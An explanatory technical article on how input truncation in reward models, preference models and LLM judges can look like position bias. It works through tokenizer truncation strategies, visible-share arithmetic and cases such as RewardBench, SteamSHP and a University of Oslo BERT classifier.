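# Truncated Inputs and Position Bias in Models That Compare Two Answers

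## How does a model compare two answers, and how much text can it read?

Developers of language models often need to know which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Asking people is slow and costly, so developers use other models for much of this work. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives an answer a numerical score. A preference model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers. Developers use the results to train chatbots and rank them against each other.

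These models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a prompt and two long answers exceed the limit, software truncates the input, usually by cutting text from the end, where the second answer is. A model that reads both answers may also favor one merely because of its place in the input, a tendency called position bias. Whether truncation can produce something that looks like position bias depends on how the model compares the answers and how much text it can read. Below, answer A is the first answer in the input and answer B is the second.

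### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that became the starting point for many text classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which "dog" stays whole and "playing" is split into "play" and "ing". A text therefore tends to have more tokens than words, and length limits are measured in tokens.

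The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. For BERT it is 512. This fixed limit comes from how the model handles word order. Like nearly all current language models, BERT is a transformer, a neural network that builds up the meaning of each token by attention, which mixes in weighted information from other tokens. Attention alone does not account for order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but does not otherwise change them. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would therefore yield the same three vectors in a different order, so designers have to add information about position separately.

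BERT uses a table to represent where each token is in the input. The table has one row for each position, and each row is a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The model adds the row for position 137 to the numbers that represent the token at that position. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave the table 512 rows in the first version of *BERT*, so an unmodified BERT has no row for a 513th token and cannot process it.

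The table is kept short mainly because longer inputs require much more computation. Attention relates every token to every other, so the work grows with the square of the length, and an input of 512 tokens needs sixteen times as many pairings as one of 128. To reduce this work, Devlin and colleagues ran 90% of BERT's training steps on inputs of 128 tokens and used 512 only for the last 10%, to train the remaining rows of the table. As a result, even within its own window, BERT was trained far less on the later positions than on the early ones.

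Other models encode the distance between two tokens instead of each token's position. DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that improves on BERT, has learned vectors for distances up to 512 and treats any greater distance as the greatest one it has a vector for, so the scheme works for inputs of any length. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) calculated in *DeBERTa* that the large version, with 24 layers that each reach across 1,022 tokens, could in theory handle 24,528 tokens. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English examinations in China, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 86.8% when they raised the input length from 512 to 768 tokens. That is encouraging, but the theoretical maximum is about 32 times the longest input they tested. The successor model, DeBERTa-v3, changes the training method but keeps the attention to relative positions (*DeBERTaV3*, 2021).

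T5, a Google model, is even simpler. Each of its attention units learns 32 numbers, one for each range of distances between tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) assigns all distances beyond 128 tokens to a single range. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this last range lets the model run on inputs of any length. However, the standard T5 setup used at most 512 tokens in pre-training, the same maximum as BERT.

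A central conclusion of Li's survey is that a model able to run on a long input may still handle it poorly. This also applies to newer models, many of which use rotary position embeddings. These rotate parts of each token's vector by an angle that grows with the token's position, some parts quickly and others slowly. Li reports a calculation for LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens. Of the 128 dimensions in each attention unit, 92 complete at least one full turn within that length. The other 36 do not, so longer inputs rotate them to angles that did not occur in training.

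"Maximum length" can therefore mean a limit the model cannot exceed, as in BERT, or a cap that a developer chose because the model was trained only on inputs up to that length or because longer inputs cost too much. The largest recent chat models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so two ordinary answers fit easily. The limit matters for the small, cheap classifiers that developers use to score answers in bulk, and wherever someone has set a low cap.

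### Three ways to compare

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is "Air scatters blue light more than red light." Answer B is "The sky reflects the ocean."

With separate scoring, the model reads the prompt with one answer at a time. It might read the question with the scattering answer and return a score of 1.4, then read the question with the ocean answer in a fresh pass and return −0.6. The answer with the higher score wins. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) note in *LLM-Blender* that the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, works this way. The reward model was trained on comparisons between answers, but it scores each answer separately.

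To turn two scores into a probability, developers usually take a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. In the example, the margin is 1.4 − (−0.6) = 2.0, so the probability that the scattering answer wins is about 0.88. If the ocean answer comes first instead, each answer keeps its score because the model reads the same two texts as before, but the order of subtraction reverses and the margin becomes −2.0. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), the ocean answer's probability of winning is about 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for the scattering answer, as before. A model that scores each answer separately therefore cannot favor a position, provided it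 gives the same text the same score each time.

In joint comparison, the model reads the prompt and both answers in one input. The model can be a trained classifier, which reads the question, the scattering answer and the ocean answer in a row and returns a margin in favor of one of them. It can also be a prompted judge, a general language model that gets the same material with a written instruction to name the better answer and replies in words. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier and checked it using ChatGPT as a prompted judge. For each prompt, ChatGPT compared the answers of eleven language models in 55 pairs, with ties allowed.

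Some systems have features of both a classifier and a judge. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 system whose input reads like an instruction to a judge. The input describes the model as an expert rater of summaries and asks for a "1" or a "2". But the developers trained the model on preferences and took the margin from the number it assigns to one chosen token.

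Two arguments favor comparing answers jointly, even though separate scoring behaves neatly. Jiang and colleagues argue that answers from good models often differ only slightly, and that even people find it hard to rate such answers without seeing them side by side. Zhang and colleagues add that giving each answer one number forces all answers into a single ranking. People sometimes prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

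Joint comparison takes more computing time than separate scoring. Ranking eleven answers takes 11 passes with separate scoring, but 110 if a joint model compares every pair in both orders. Joint comparison also requires a longer input. If the prompt has 100 tokens and each answer has 250, separate scoring needs 350 tokens at a time, which is within BERT's limit, but joint comparison needs 600, which exceeds it.

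### PairRanker, a trained joint classifier

PairRanker, the classifier from Jiang and colleagues, compares two answers jointly. Its input is a single sequence, [x; A; B], made up of the prompt, answer A and answer B, with a special separator token marking each part. A DeBERTa model with about 400 million parameters processes the whole sequence, and attention lets the tokens of each answer draw on the other answer as well as on the prompt.

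After the last layer, the vector at each of these announcing tokens serves as a summary of the part it introduces. PairRanker joins the prompt's vector to answer A's and passes the result through a small network, which returns a score for A. It scores B the same way and compares the answers by the difference between their scores. Because the model processes both answers together, A's score also depends on B and may change if A is paired with a different answer.

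Jiang and colleagues used automatic measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer to decide which answer in each training pair was better. Training raises the score of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. They also shuffled the order of the two answers within each pair, because the model encodes positions and its verdict on [x; A; B] might disagree with its verdict on [x; B; A]. They expected a model trained with better answers in both positions to learn "to be consistent with itself". If the better answer had always come first, the model could have scored perfectly in training by learning to pick the first answer. Shuffling prevents this, but some order dependence may remain.

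Jiang and colleagues report a gain from joint reading. The answers PairRanker chose had an average rank of 3.20 among the eleven candidates, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 for SummaReranker, which reads the prompt with one candidate at a time. But the ranks came from ChatGPT's pairwise comparisons, and Jiang and colleagues could not afford a large human evaluation. ChatGPT also read the answers jointly, so the result is stronger evidence that two joint methods agree with each other than that PairRanker agrees with people.

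### Why a joint verdict can change with the order

Let s(u, v) be the margin when text u comes first and text v second. A positive margin favors the first text. A model that ignores order must satisfy s(v, u) = −s(u, v), a property that Zhang and colleagues call skew-symmetry. Separate scoring always satisfies it, because s(u, v) is r(x, u) − r(x, v). In joint comparison, s(u, v) and s(v, u) are outputs for two different inputs, and the usual design does not enforce any relation between them. Suppose a classifier returns 1.0 with the scattering answer first and 0.2 with the ocean answer first. Both margins are positive, so whichever answer comes first wins. The scattering answer wins by more, which shows that the model favors it, but not strongly enough to overcome the advantage of coming first.

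The asymmetry may have more than one cause. In PairRanker, the two answers follow different separator tokens, and answer A is closer to the prompt than answer B. Zhang and colleagues point to position encoding and causal attention. Most chat models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use answer A when it processes answer B, but not the reverse. BERT and DeBERTa use attention that runs in both directions, so this cause does not apply to them. The design could produce a bias toward either answer, and only measurement can show which occurs in a given model.

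### Lost text is not position bias

Both answers in the sky example fit easily within the input limit of any of these models, so neither is truncated. The verdict may still depend on the order of the answers, which is position bias.

Truncation can also occur without favoring either position. The model card for LLM-Blender's *PairRanker* lists a cap of 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each answer, or 384 in all. (A later model in the same family allows 1,224 for the prompt and 412 for each answer, or 2,048 in all.) Outputs in the training data average 66 tokens, so a typical answer fits. If both answers are 300 tokens long, each loses 172. A longer answer loses more, but its position doesn't affect how much is cut. The missing text may well lead to a wrong verdict. Truncation can cause the same problem when a model scores each answer separately, even though there is no first or second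 position.

Truncation and position bias become hard to tell apart when a single limit covers the whole input and the software cuts text from the end. Answer B then loses text because it comes second. If the model chooses answer A, the verdict alone does not show whether the model favors the first position or did not see the rest of answer B.

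## What is lost when the prompt and both answers do not fit?

In the dataset described in *Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025), the prompt averages 25 tokens, answer A 325 and answer B 349. Three texts of these lengths come to 699 tokens. The input also needs special tokens to mark where its parts begin and end. One at the start and a separator after each text bring the total to 703. BERT can read 512 tokens, so 191 must be cut, and the truncation method determines which texts lose them.

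### Cutting from the end

Let L be the context window, or a lower cap if the developer has set one. Let s be the number of special tokens, and let p, a and b be the lengths of the prompt, answer A and answer B. The software sets aside room for the special tokens, which leaves L − s tokens for text. Right truncation keeps the text from the beginning until that room runs out. The prompt takes p tokens, answer A takes a, and answer B gets whatever remains:

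tokens of B left = max(0, min(b, L − s − p − a))

The minimum caps the number of tokens B keeps at b, its full length, and the maximum stops that number from falling below zero. Dividing the result by b gives B's visible share, the fraction of an answer's tokens left after truncation.

In the example, B keeps 512 − 4 − 25 − 325 = 158 tokens, so its visible share is 45%, compared with 100% for A. All 191 lost tokens come from B, although it is only 24 tokens longer than A.

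How much of B is kept depends on the length of the prompt and A, which come before it. B stays whole as long as A has no more than 134 tokens. Beyond that, each extra token in A removes one from B, and once A reaches 483 tokens, none of B is left. That is not an extreme length, since the longest answer A in the same dataset had 793 tokens. A long prompt has the same effect: with A at 325 tokens, all of B is cut once the prompt reaches 183. A loses nothing until all of B has been cut. Once the input is too long, B's own length does not affect how many of its tokens are kept. A 600-token answer B would also keep 158 tokens, but that would be only 26% of the answer.

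If the developer swaps the two answers, the 349-token answer is now complete, and the 325-token answer is cut to 134 tokens, or 41% of its length. The swap therefore changes both the order of the answers and the text the model can read.

The visible share is measured in tokens, regardless of what they contain. The missing 55% of an answer might be further examples or the step where a calculation goes wrong.

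### Other ways to cut

Left truncation removes tokens from the beginning. In the example, it leaves all of B, the last 159 tokens of A (49%) and none of the prompt. Right truncation cuts off the end of B, but left truncation makes A start in the middle of a sentence. The model also has to compare the two answers without the question they respond to.

Software can also remove tokens one at a time from whichever answer is currently longer. B first loses 24 tokens to match A's length, and then the two lose tokens in turn. The prompt and the special tokens leave room for 483 answer tokens, so one answer keeps 242 and the other 241. If B keeps the extra token, 69% of B and 74% of A remain visible. The shares differ slightly because the method leaves the answers with almost equal numbers of tokens, and B was longer to begin with.

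### How common tokenizers choose what to cut

Few developers write this arithmetic themselves. Many use Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, whose tokenizers can truncate text as they convert it to tokens. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* describes the options in version 5.8.1 of the library. By default, the tokenizer cuts nothing. If a developer turns truncation on without choosing a strategy, the tokenizer uses "longest first", which removes tokens from the longer of two texts, as in the last example. The alternatives, "only first" and "only second", remove tokens from only the first or only the second text. Another option sets whether the tokenizer cuts from the right or the left, and its default varies between tokenizers. If the developer gives no maximum length, the tokenizer uses the one stored with the model.

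The library's "fast" tokenizers rely on separate code written in Rust, which appears in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*. Its default truncation settings are to shorten the longest text first, cut from the right side and keep at most 512 tokens. A developer who uses this code directly and keeps the defaults would be limited to 512 tokens, even with a model that can read far more.

These tokenizers accept one text or a pair of texts, but a comparison has three, so longest first may not protect answer B as well as it seems to. In the standard layouts listed in Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a BERT-style input has two special tokens for a single text and three for a pair. The layout in the example has four, so it needs custom code. A developer who stays with the standard layouts has to combine some of the texts, and the result depends heavily on which ones. The table applies the rules in the Rust code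 to the example, always cutting from the right.

| How the developer passes the texts | Strategy | Left of A | Left of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and A together, then B | Longest first | 230 (71%) | 254 (73%) |
| Prompt and A together, then B | Only first | 135 (42%) | 349 (100%) |
| Prompt and A together, then B | Only second | 325 (100%) | 159 (46%) |
| Prompt, then A and B together | Longest first | 325 (100%) | 159 (46%) |
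| Prompt, then A and B together | Only first | error | error |
| All three in one string | Longest first | 325 (100%) | 160 (46%) |
| All three in one string | Only second | error | error |

With longest-first truncation, the two answers keep similar shares if the prompt and A form one text and B forms the other. If A and B form one text and the prompt the other, all the removed tokens come from B. The combined text has 674 tokens and the prompt only 25, so the tokenizer cuts the end of the combined text, where B is. A developer who sees "longest first" in code therefore cannot tell from that alone whether it truncates the answers evenly.

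The errors in the table are useful because they stop the run before the model can return a verdict on truncated input. "Only first" fails when the prompt is the first text, because the tokenizer would have to remove 190 tokens from a text that has 25.

Joining all three texts into one string removes most of this protection. The tokenizer has no record of where A ends and B begins, so "longest first" has no separate texts to compare and simply cuts the end of the string. "Only second" still produces an error because there is no second text. But a developer who only turns truncation on gets no error and loses more than half of B.

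Prompted judges usually receive their material in this joined form. The input format for chat models includes markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* shows that the library writes these markers into the text before tokenizing it, so any later truncation treats them as ordinary text. The library can also format and tokenize a conversation in one step. Truncation in that step is either on or off, with off as the default, and the resulting sequence has no separate slots for A and B.

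### When the software gives a warning

Transformers has a warning for inputs that are too long, but it does not appear when the tokenizer has cut the input to fit. Hugging Face's *Warning about too long input for fast tokenizers too*, a change to the library's code, displays the warning if the developer has set no maximum length and the finished input is still longer than the model's maximum. The code displays the message only once, however many inputs are too long.

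The warning can also be wrong. When a user called marksverhdei gave T5's tokenizer 2,000 copies of a nonsense word, it warned that 4,001 tokens exceeded the maximum of 512 and would cause errors. The person who replied agreed that T5 has no fixed maximum. 512 is only its training length.

If a developer turns truncation on but neither the developer nor the model supplies a maximum length, the tokenizer logs a warning that it will not truncate the input. A BERT model would then get all 703 tokens and fail, which is at least easy to notice. A user ran into this warning in the Hugging Face forum thread *Truncation of input data for Summarization pipeline*.

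Another message appears when some tokenizers use the longest-first strategy to cut a pair of texts. NDugar asked other users about it in *What does this warning mean*. According to the message, the tokenizer will not return the tokens it removes, so the list of them will be empty "even if some tokens have been removed". The message doesn't include how many tokens were removed or from which text. With the other strategies, a developer can ask for the removed tokens and count them.

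Truncating long inputs without warning is a design choice. Modular's *PromptTooLongError* documents an error that the company's software raises instead when a prompt exceeds the limit. The error includes the prompt's length and the limit, so the program that sent the prompt can respond, for example by cutting the text and trying again.

Developers who use Transformers can get the same information by tokenizing the prompt and each answer separately with truncation off, counting the tokens, and putting the counts into the formula above. The library has a function that returns the number of special tokens. The results show the visible share of each answer for every pair in a dataset and how many pairs the limit affects. An average can mislead, because a dataset in which B keeps 80% on average may contain mostly complete pairs and a few in which B is almost entirely missing.

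### What else can vanish

Many instructions for judges put the request for a verdict, such as "Which answer is better, A or B?", after both answers. Right truncation then removes the request before it reaches answer B. If the request takes 20 tokens and the input is 20 tokens too long, both answers remain complete, with visible shares of 100%, but the request is missing. A chat model might then continue writing answer B or comment on the topic. The marker that opens the model's reply may also be missing, because it comes at the end of the input.

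If truncation removes instructions placed after the answers, a developer may notice, since the output will often contain no verdict. Some layouts also place the prompt after the answers, and its loss is harder to detect because the judge can still pick a winner without seeing the question. Left truncation keeps the end of the input but may remove instructions at the beginning.

Losing a special token can cause scoring errors even when nearly all the text remains. Many reward models use causal attention, so only the last token can use information from the whole answer. Developers therefore take the score from that position, which is marked by an end token. If truncation removes the end token, the software may take the score from the wrong position.

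Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the developers of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, found such a case while investigating a different problem. A user had measured how often one reward model agreed with the preferences in a dataset. The number of inputs the model processed at a time should have made no difference, but agreement was 42.9% with one input, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

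During testing, the developers printed the tokens that went into a different reward model, based on Mistral 7B. Three of the five inputs shown ended with the end token, but the other two stopped mid-text because the tokenizer had cut them from the right. It had not put the end token back, even though the developers had turned on the option to add it.

They responded by turning truncation off and moving the padding (filler tokens that bring shorter inputs up to a common length) to the left. They report that results varied less afterwards. For the reward model in the original complaint, agreement ranged from 45.2% to 46.1% as the number of inputs processed at a time went from 1 to 20. But they had also corrected the chat format for these runs, and describe the truncation problem as potentially unrelated to the complaint. The printed tokens are direct evidence that truncation can remove the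 end token, but the agreement figures do not show how much losing it changes the scores, because several things changed at once and the printed tokens came from another model.

Turning truncation off also doesn't help with a model such as BERT, which cannot run on an input longer than its limit. The software has to cut the text and then restore the end token. A truncation function in PyTorch's documentation can do this by shortening the list of tokens to the limit and replacing the last remaining token with the end token. The answer loses one more token of text, but the software can again find the right place to take the score.

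## Why would losing part of answer B make a model choose answer A, and has this been observed?

A model that cannot read all of answer B still has to choose, and it favors answer A only if it counts the missing text against B. If it instead treats an unseen answer as about as good as a typical one, it makes more mistakes but favors neither position.

### What a missing answer does to the verdict

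The following illustrative model does not describe any particular judge. Each answer has a quality, a number drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two thirds of answers fall between −1 and 1. Truncation has removed all of B, but the judge measures A's quality exactly. It chooses A if that quality exceeds a threshold t, and B otherwise.

An average answer B has quality 0, so the best threshold is 0. Half of all answers exceed that threshold, so the judge chooses A half the time.

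Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Suppose the judge compares two texts in both orders, and let p be the probability that an answer exceeds the threshold. With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one text exceeds it, and that text wins in both orders. With probability p², both exceed it, and whichever comes first wins. With probability (1 − p)², neither exceeds it, and whichever comes second wins. Position consistency is therefore 2p(1 − p).

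Accuracy follows from the same three cases. If only one text exceeds the threshold, it is the better one, so both verdicts are right. In all other pairs the two orders produce opposite winners, so exactly one of the two verdicts is right. This gives

accuracy = 2p(1 − p) + ½ × [1 − 2p(1 − p)] = ½ + p(1 − p).

With a threshold of 0, p is one half, accuracy is 75% and consistency is 50%, so losing B makes the judge contradict itself in half of all pairs. It still chooses each position equally often.

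Now suppose the judge treats a missing answer as poor and lowers the threshold to −1. About 84% of answers exceed −1, so the judge chooses A 84% of the time (p = 0.84). Accuracy falls to 63% and consistency to 27%.

| Threshold | A chosen | Accuracy | Same text wins in both orders | First text wins in both orders | Second text wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
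| −0.5 | 69% | 71% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| −1 | 84% | 63% | 27% | 71% | 3% |
| −2 | 98% | 52% | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Low consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a judge favors A. The inconsistent pairs in the top row split evenly between the two positions, but in nearly all of those in the third row, the judge chose whichever text came first.

Right truncation usually leaves part of B, so it does less damage than losing all of B. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for complete answers with its scores for their first 100 tokens, and found a correlation of 0.81. Suppose the visible part of B has the same correlation with B's quality, and the judge allows for the missing text by moving its estimate of B toward the average by the right amount. The difference between its estimates for A and B then has a correlation of √((1 + 0.81²)/2) = 0.91 with the true difference in quality.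 Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so the judge would choose the better answer 86% of the time. By a similar calculation, it would choose the same answer in both orders 79% of the time, and it would still choose A half the time.

These figures are probably too favorable. Some of the answers had fewer than 100 tokens, so their partial and full scores were identical, which raises the correlation. But there is other evidence that the beginning of an answer is informative. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on only the first 50% or 40% of each answer's tokens performed about as well as models trained on full answers.

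### What could lower the threshold

If a developer truncates the training pairs in the same way as the test pairs, the model can learn the right threshold for choosing between A and B. When the labels favor neither position, B wins half of the truncated training pairs, so a model that scores B lower for its missing text has a higher training loss. A bias toward A therefore needs another cause, such as training pairs that differ from the test pairs or labels that favor A.

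Ordinary training on complete answers does not teach a model how to treat an unfinished one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that a reward model's output partway through an answer should equal the expected final score given the text so far, which corresponds to a threshold of 0. Nikulkov trained seven standard reward models and found that their outputs halfway through both answers ranked 48% to 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 84% to 94% at the end. The halfway rankings were close to chance, but accuracy alone does not show whether the models' outputs for unfinished answers are too low.

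If every training pair fits within the input limit, every short answer B the model sees in training is complete. If people preferred longer answers in that data, the model learns to score short ones lower. When it later receives a longer pair with answer B cut from 349 tokens to 158, nothing in its training helps it tell the fragment from a complete short answer, so it can score the fragment lower too.

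How much this matters depends on how strongly the labels favor longer answers, and that preference can be slight. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that the longer reply is preferred in 52.9% of pairs in the test split of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot replies. In *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of human preferences in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that ten of twelve prompted judges favored longer answers more often than the human annotators did.

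A judge model can also favor complete answers without favoring longer ones. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the two preferences separately with five prompted judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was mechanically truncated. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs.

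Penalizing an incomplete answer is reasonable if its author stopped halfway, but not if the software removed the ending, because then B loses for a fault its author didn't cause. The test is small and the judge models are no longer current, but it is the most direct evidence that missing text can count against an answer.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used newer judges, but its results are harder to interpret. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored feedback for dental hygiene students, one answer at a time. Thirty-five answers had reached a cap of 1,536 tokens. Every judge gave these a lower average score for following instructions than it gave 365 answers that had not reached the cap, by 0.17 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four judges also scored them lower on relevance, by 0.37 to 0.55. However, nearly all of the 35 had finished the feedback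 and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the cap. Their completeness scores were about the same as those of the other answers, and slightly higher with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the judges were probably reacting to the extra text and not to anything missing.

If A wins more often than B in the training data, a model learns to favor A when it is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues shuffled PairRanker's training pairs to avoid the extreme case, in which the preferred answer always comes first. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the same precaution for its preference models.

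Truncation can make a milder skew in the training labels matter more. The Oslo classifier discussed below had training labels for overall quality that were 44.3% A and 30.1% B, with the rest ties. The illustrative judge sees only A, so the probability that A is better is the share of answers worse than A. With balanced labels, the judge chooses A when this probability exceeds 50%. The skewed labels multiply the odds in favor of A by 44.3/30.1, or about 1.5, which lowers the cutoff to 40.5%. The judge then chooses A whenever A's quality is above −0.24, which happens 60% of the time. If the judge could see both answers perfectly, it would choose the better one and the skew would make no difference.

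With texts of average length in the Oslo example, B starts at about position 353 of BERT's 512, among the positions that Devlin and colleagues trained least. Fine-tuning, the later training for a specific task, can add to the imbalance. Tao, Feng and Zhao fine-tuned BERT to find answers to questions in a passage (*A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, 2023). Every step updated the first position, but only 62.58% of steps updated the last, because most inputs were too short to reach it.

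F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers from 0 to 100, was lower when the answer began later in the input. It was 65.4 for answers beginning in the first quarter of positions, 58.5 in the second, 57.4 in the third and 57.0 in the last. Most of the drop came between the first and second quarters. Since A also extends well into the third quarter in the Oslo example, this gives B only a small disadvantage.

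Tao and colleagues then moved a random amount of padding to the front during fine-tuning, so that late positions received more updates. This raised F1 from 58.8 to 59.8 for a BERT model trained on 100-word passages and tested on passages of 100 to 800 words. Training on 400-word passages without this change gave 64.8, so the length of the training passages mattered much more. These results are for question answering. In a comparison of two answers, processing B poorly would mainly add noise. It would favor A only if the model also gave lower scores to text it processed poorly.

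Training can, by chance, make a model favor the first answer even when truncation treats both answers alike. Kirin examined a small evaluator that compares two replies using the internal states of a language model. The language model reads each reply in a separate input with its own length limit, so a long first reply cannot cause the second to be cut off. The evaluator also saw the replies in random order during training. It still developed an order offset, which is the average of the part of the comparison score that stays the same when the replies are swapped. The offset was +0.53 after one pass through the training data, +1.26 after two, +0.83 after three and −0.04 after four, where positive values favor the first reply.

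After the second pass, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first, even when the order was swapped, in 75.8% of pairs. The illustrative judge with a threshold of −1 does the same in 71% of pairs because it cannot see B. The two would look similar from their verdicts alone.

Left truncation can distinguish these causes because it removes text from A before B. If missing text counts against an answer, cutting from the left should shift the verdict toward B. In the illustrative model, a judge that sees only B and has a threshold of −1 chooses B 84% of the time. An offset like the one in Kirin's evaluator would still favor A. Left and right truncation are not perfectly symmetrical, since left truncation also removes the prompt, and an answer without its beginning may read differently from one without its end.

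### SteamSHP and the empty answer

SteamSHP-Large, a preference model with 780 million parameters, has been run without an answer B. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the model's documentation, describes an input that contains a post, response A, response B and the question of which response is better. The model then outputs the letter A or B. To score a single answer, the user puts it in place A, puts a period in place B, and takes the probability of the letter A as the score.

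That probability is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.0. In one example, someone receives 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 and asks what to do with them. Response A suggests freezing the juice and zest. The model chooses response B when it is "Lime marmalade lol", but gives the same response A a probability of 0.86 when B is only a period.

The model clearly doesn't treat an empty answer B as one of average quality, because it would then reject weak answers in place A much more often. The scores it gives answers in place A when B is empty still separate good answers from weak ones. Comparing two of these scores predicts people's preferences with an accuracy only 0.005 lower than comparing both answers in one input.

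But replacing answer B with a lone period differs from truncating it in two ways. A period is a complete and useless reply, so the model should prefer almost anything to it, while right truncation might leave 158 tokens of a good answer, which would be some reason to choose B. The input with the period also keeps its final question, which right truncation would remove first. Stanford NLP gives no scores for the reverse case, with a period as answer A and a real answer as answer B, so the figures do not show how much of A's advantage is due to its position.

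SteamSHP also gives some reason to doubt that training on overlong pairs would fix the problem. Its training loss did not converge when inputs exceeded 512 tokens, and Stanford NLP kept them under 500 where possible by shortening the post. It is unclear from the documentation whether the overlong inputs were truncated, so the failure may have had a cause other than truncation.

### The University of Oslo classifier

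Researchers have measured how truncation affects accuracy more often than how it affects the choice between A and B. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt exceeded their context window. Accuracy often fell substantially for models with short windows and less for those with long ones, which suggests that the difficulty of the long examples doesn't fully explain the drop. In the illustrative model, accuracy falls under both thresholds, so lower accuracy cannot show a tilt toward A.

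Andresen and colleagues at the University of Oslo suspected that truncation favors A. They built their classifier for a 2025 shared task in which teams competed to predict which of two answers people preferred. Human annotators had labeled each pair as A, B, both good or both bad on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The organizers released 99 pairs for development and kept 1,248 for the final test.

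The classifier is a BERT model with 110 million parameters that takes the prompt and both answers as a single input. It has five small output layers, one for each criterion, and each predicts one of the four labels. The team trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of nearly 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They paired the answers and turned the scores into labels, using the closest available score for each criterion. They found no suitable score for naturalness, so they labeled every training pair A on that criterion.

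They noticed the 512-token limit only late in development. Their inputs average 699 tokens, and many exceeded the limit. They "suspect that this has led to answer A being favored".

A count of the classifier's predictions supports this suspicion. For 61 of the 99 pairs, it predicted "both good" on every criterion except naturalness, where it always predicted A. Its predictions for the remaining pairs included 36 for A and 28 for B. A was shorter than B in 23 of the 36 predictions for A, while B was not shorter than A in any of the 28 predictions for B.

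Right truncation, the usual method, could explain this pattern if the classifier prefers whichever answer looks longer. In a pair with a prompt of average length, the two answers share 483 tokens. After truncation, B looks longer than A only if it really is longer and A has at most 241 tokens, since an A with more tokens would take up more than half of the space. Consistent with the counts, such a classifier would never choose a B shorter than A and would often choose an A shorter than the full B.

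A classifier that receives both answers in full, but favors longer ones and has a fixed lean toward A, would also produce these counts. It would choose B only when B is longer by enough to overcome the lean, so it would choose A even when A is slightly shorter. The verdict should depend on the length of A if truncation is the cause, and on the difference in length between the two answers if the cause is a fixed lean. Andresen and colleagues do not give the lengths of individual pairs, so their counts fit either explanation.

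They tried two changes that could have shown whether truncating B made the classifier favor A. First, they truncated A and B equally, which did not significantly improve accuracy. This is mild evidence against a large effect, but equal truncation also removes text from A, which can cancel any gain. They do not report whether the classifier chose A less often afterwards. They also replaced BERT with Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens and could have processed these pairs without truncation. The Longformer classifier worked but was too slow for the time they had left, and they give no scores for it.

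The table shows the accuracy of the BERT classifier and of always giving the most common label in the development pairs. The organizers published their own test scores for the same team. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists the submission as late and unranked.

| Criterion | Development | Always the most common label | Test, team's paper | Test, task overview |
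|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 58.6% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Naturalness | 51.5% | 51.5% | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| Truthfulness | 82.8% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| Safety | 96.0% | 97.0% | 91.0% | 83.3% |
| Overall quality | 57.6% | 56.6% | 24.7% | 10.1% |

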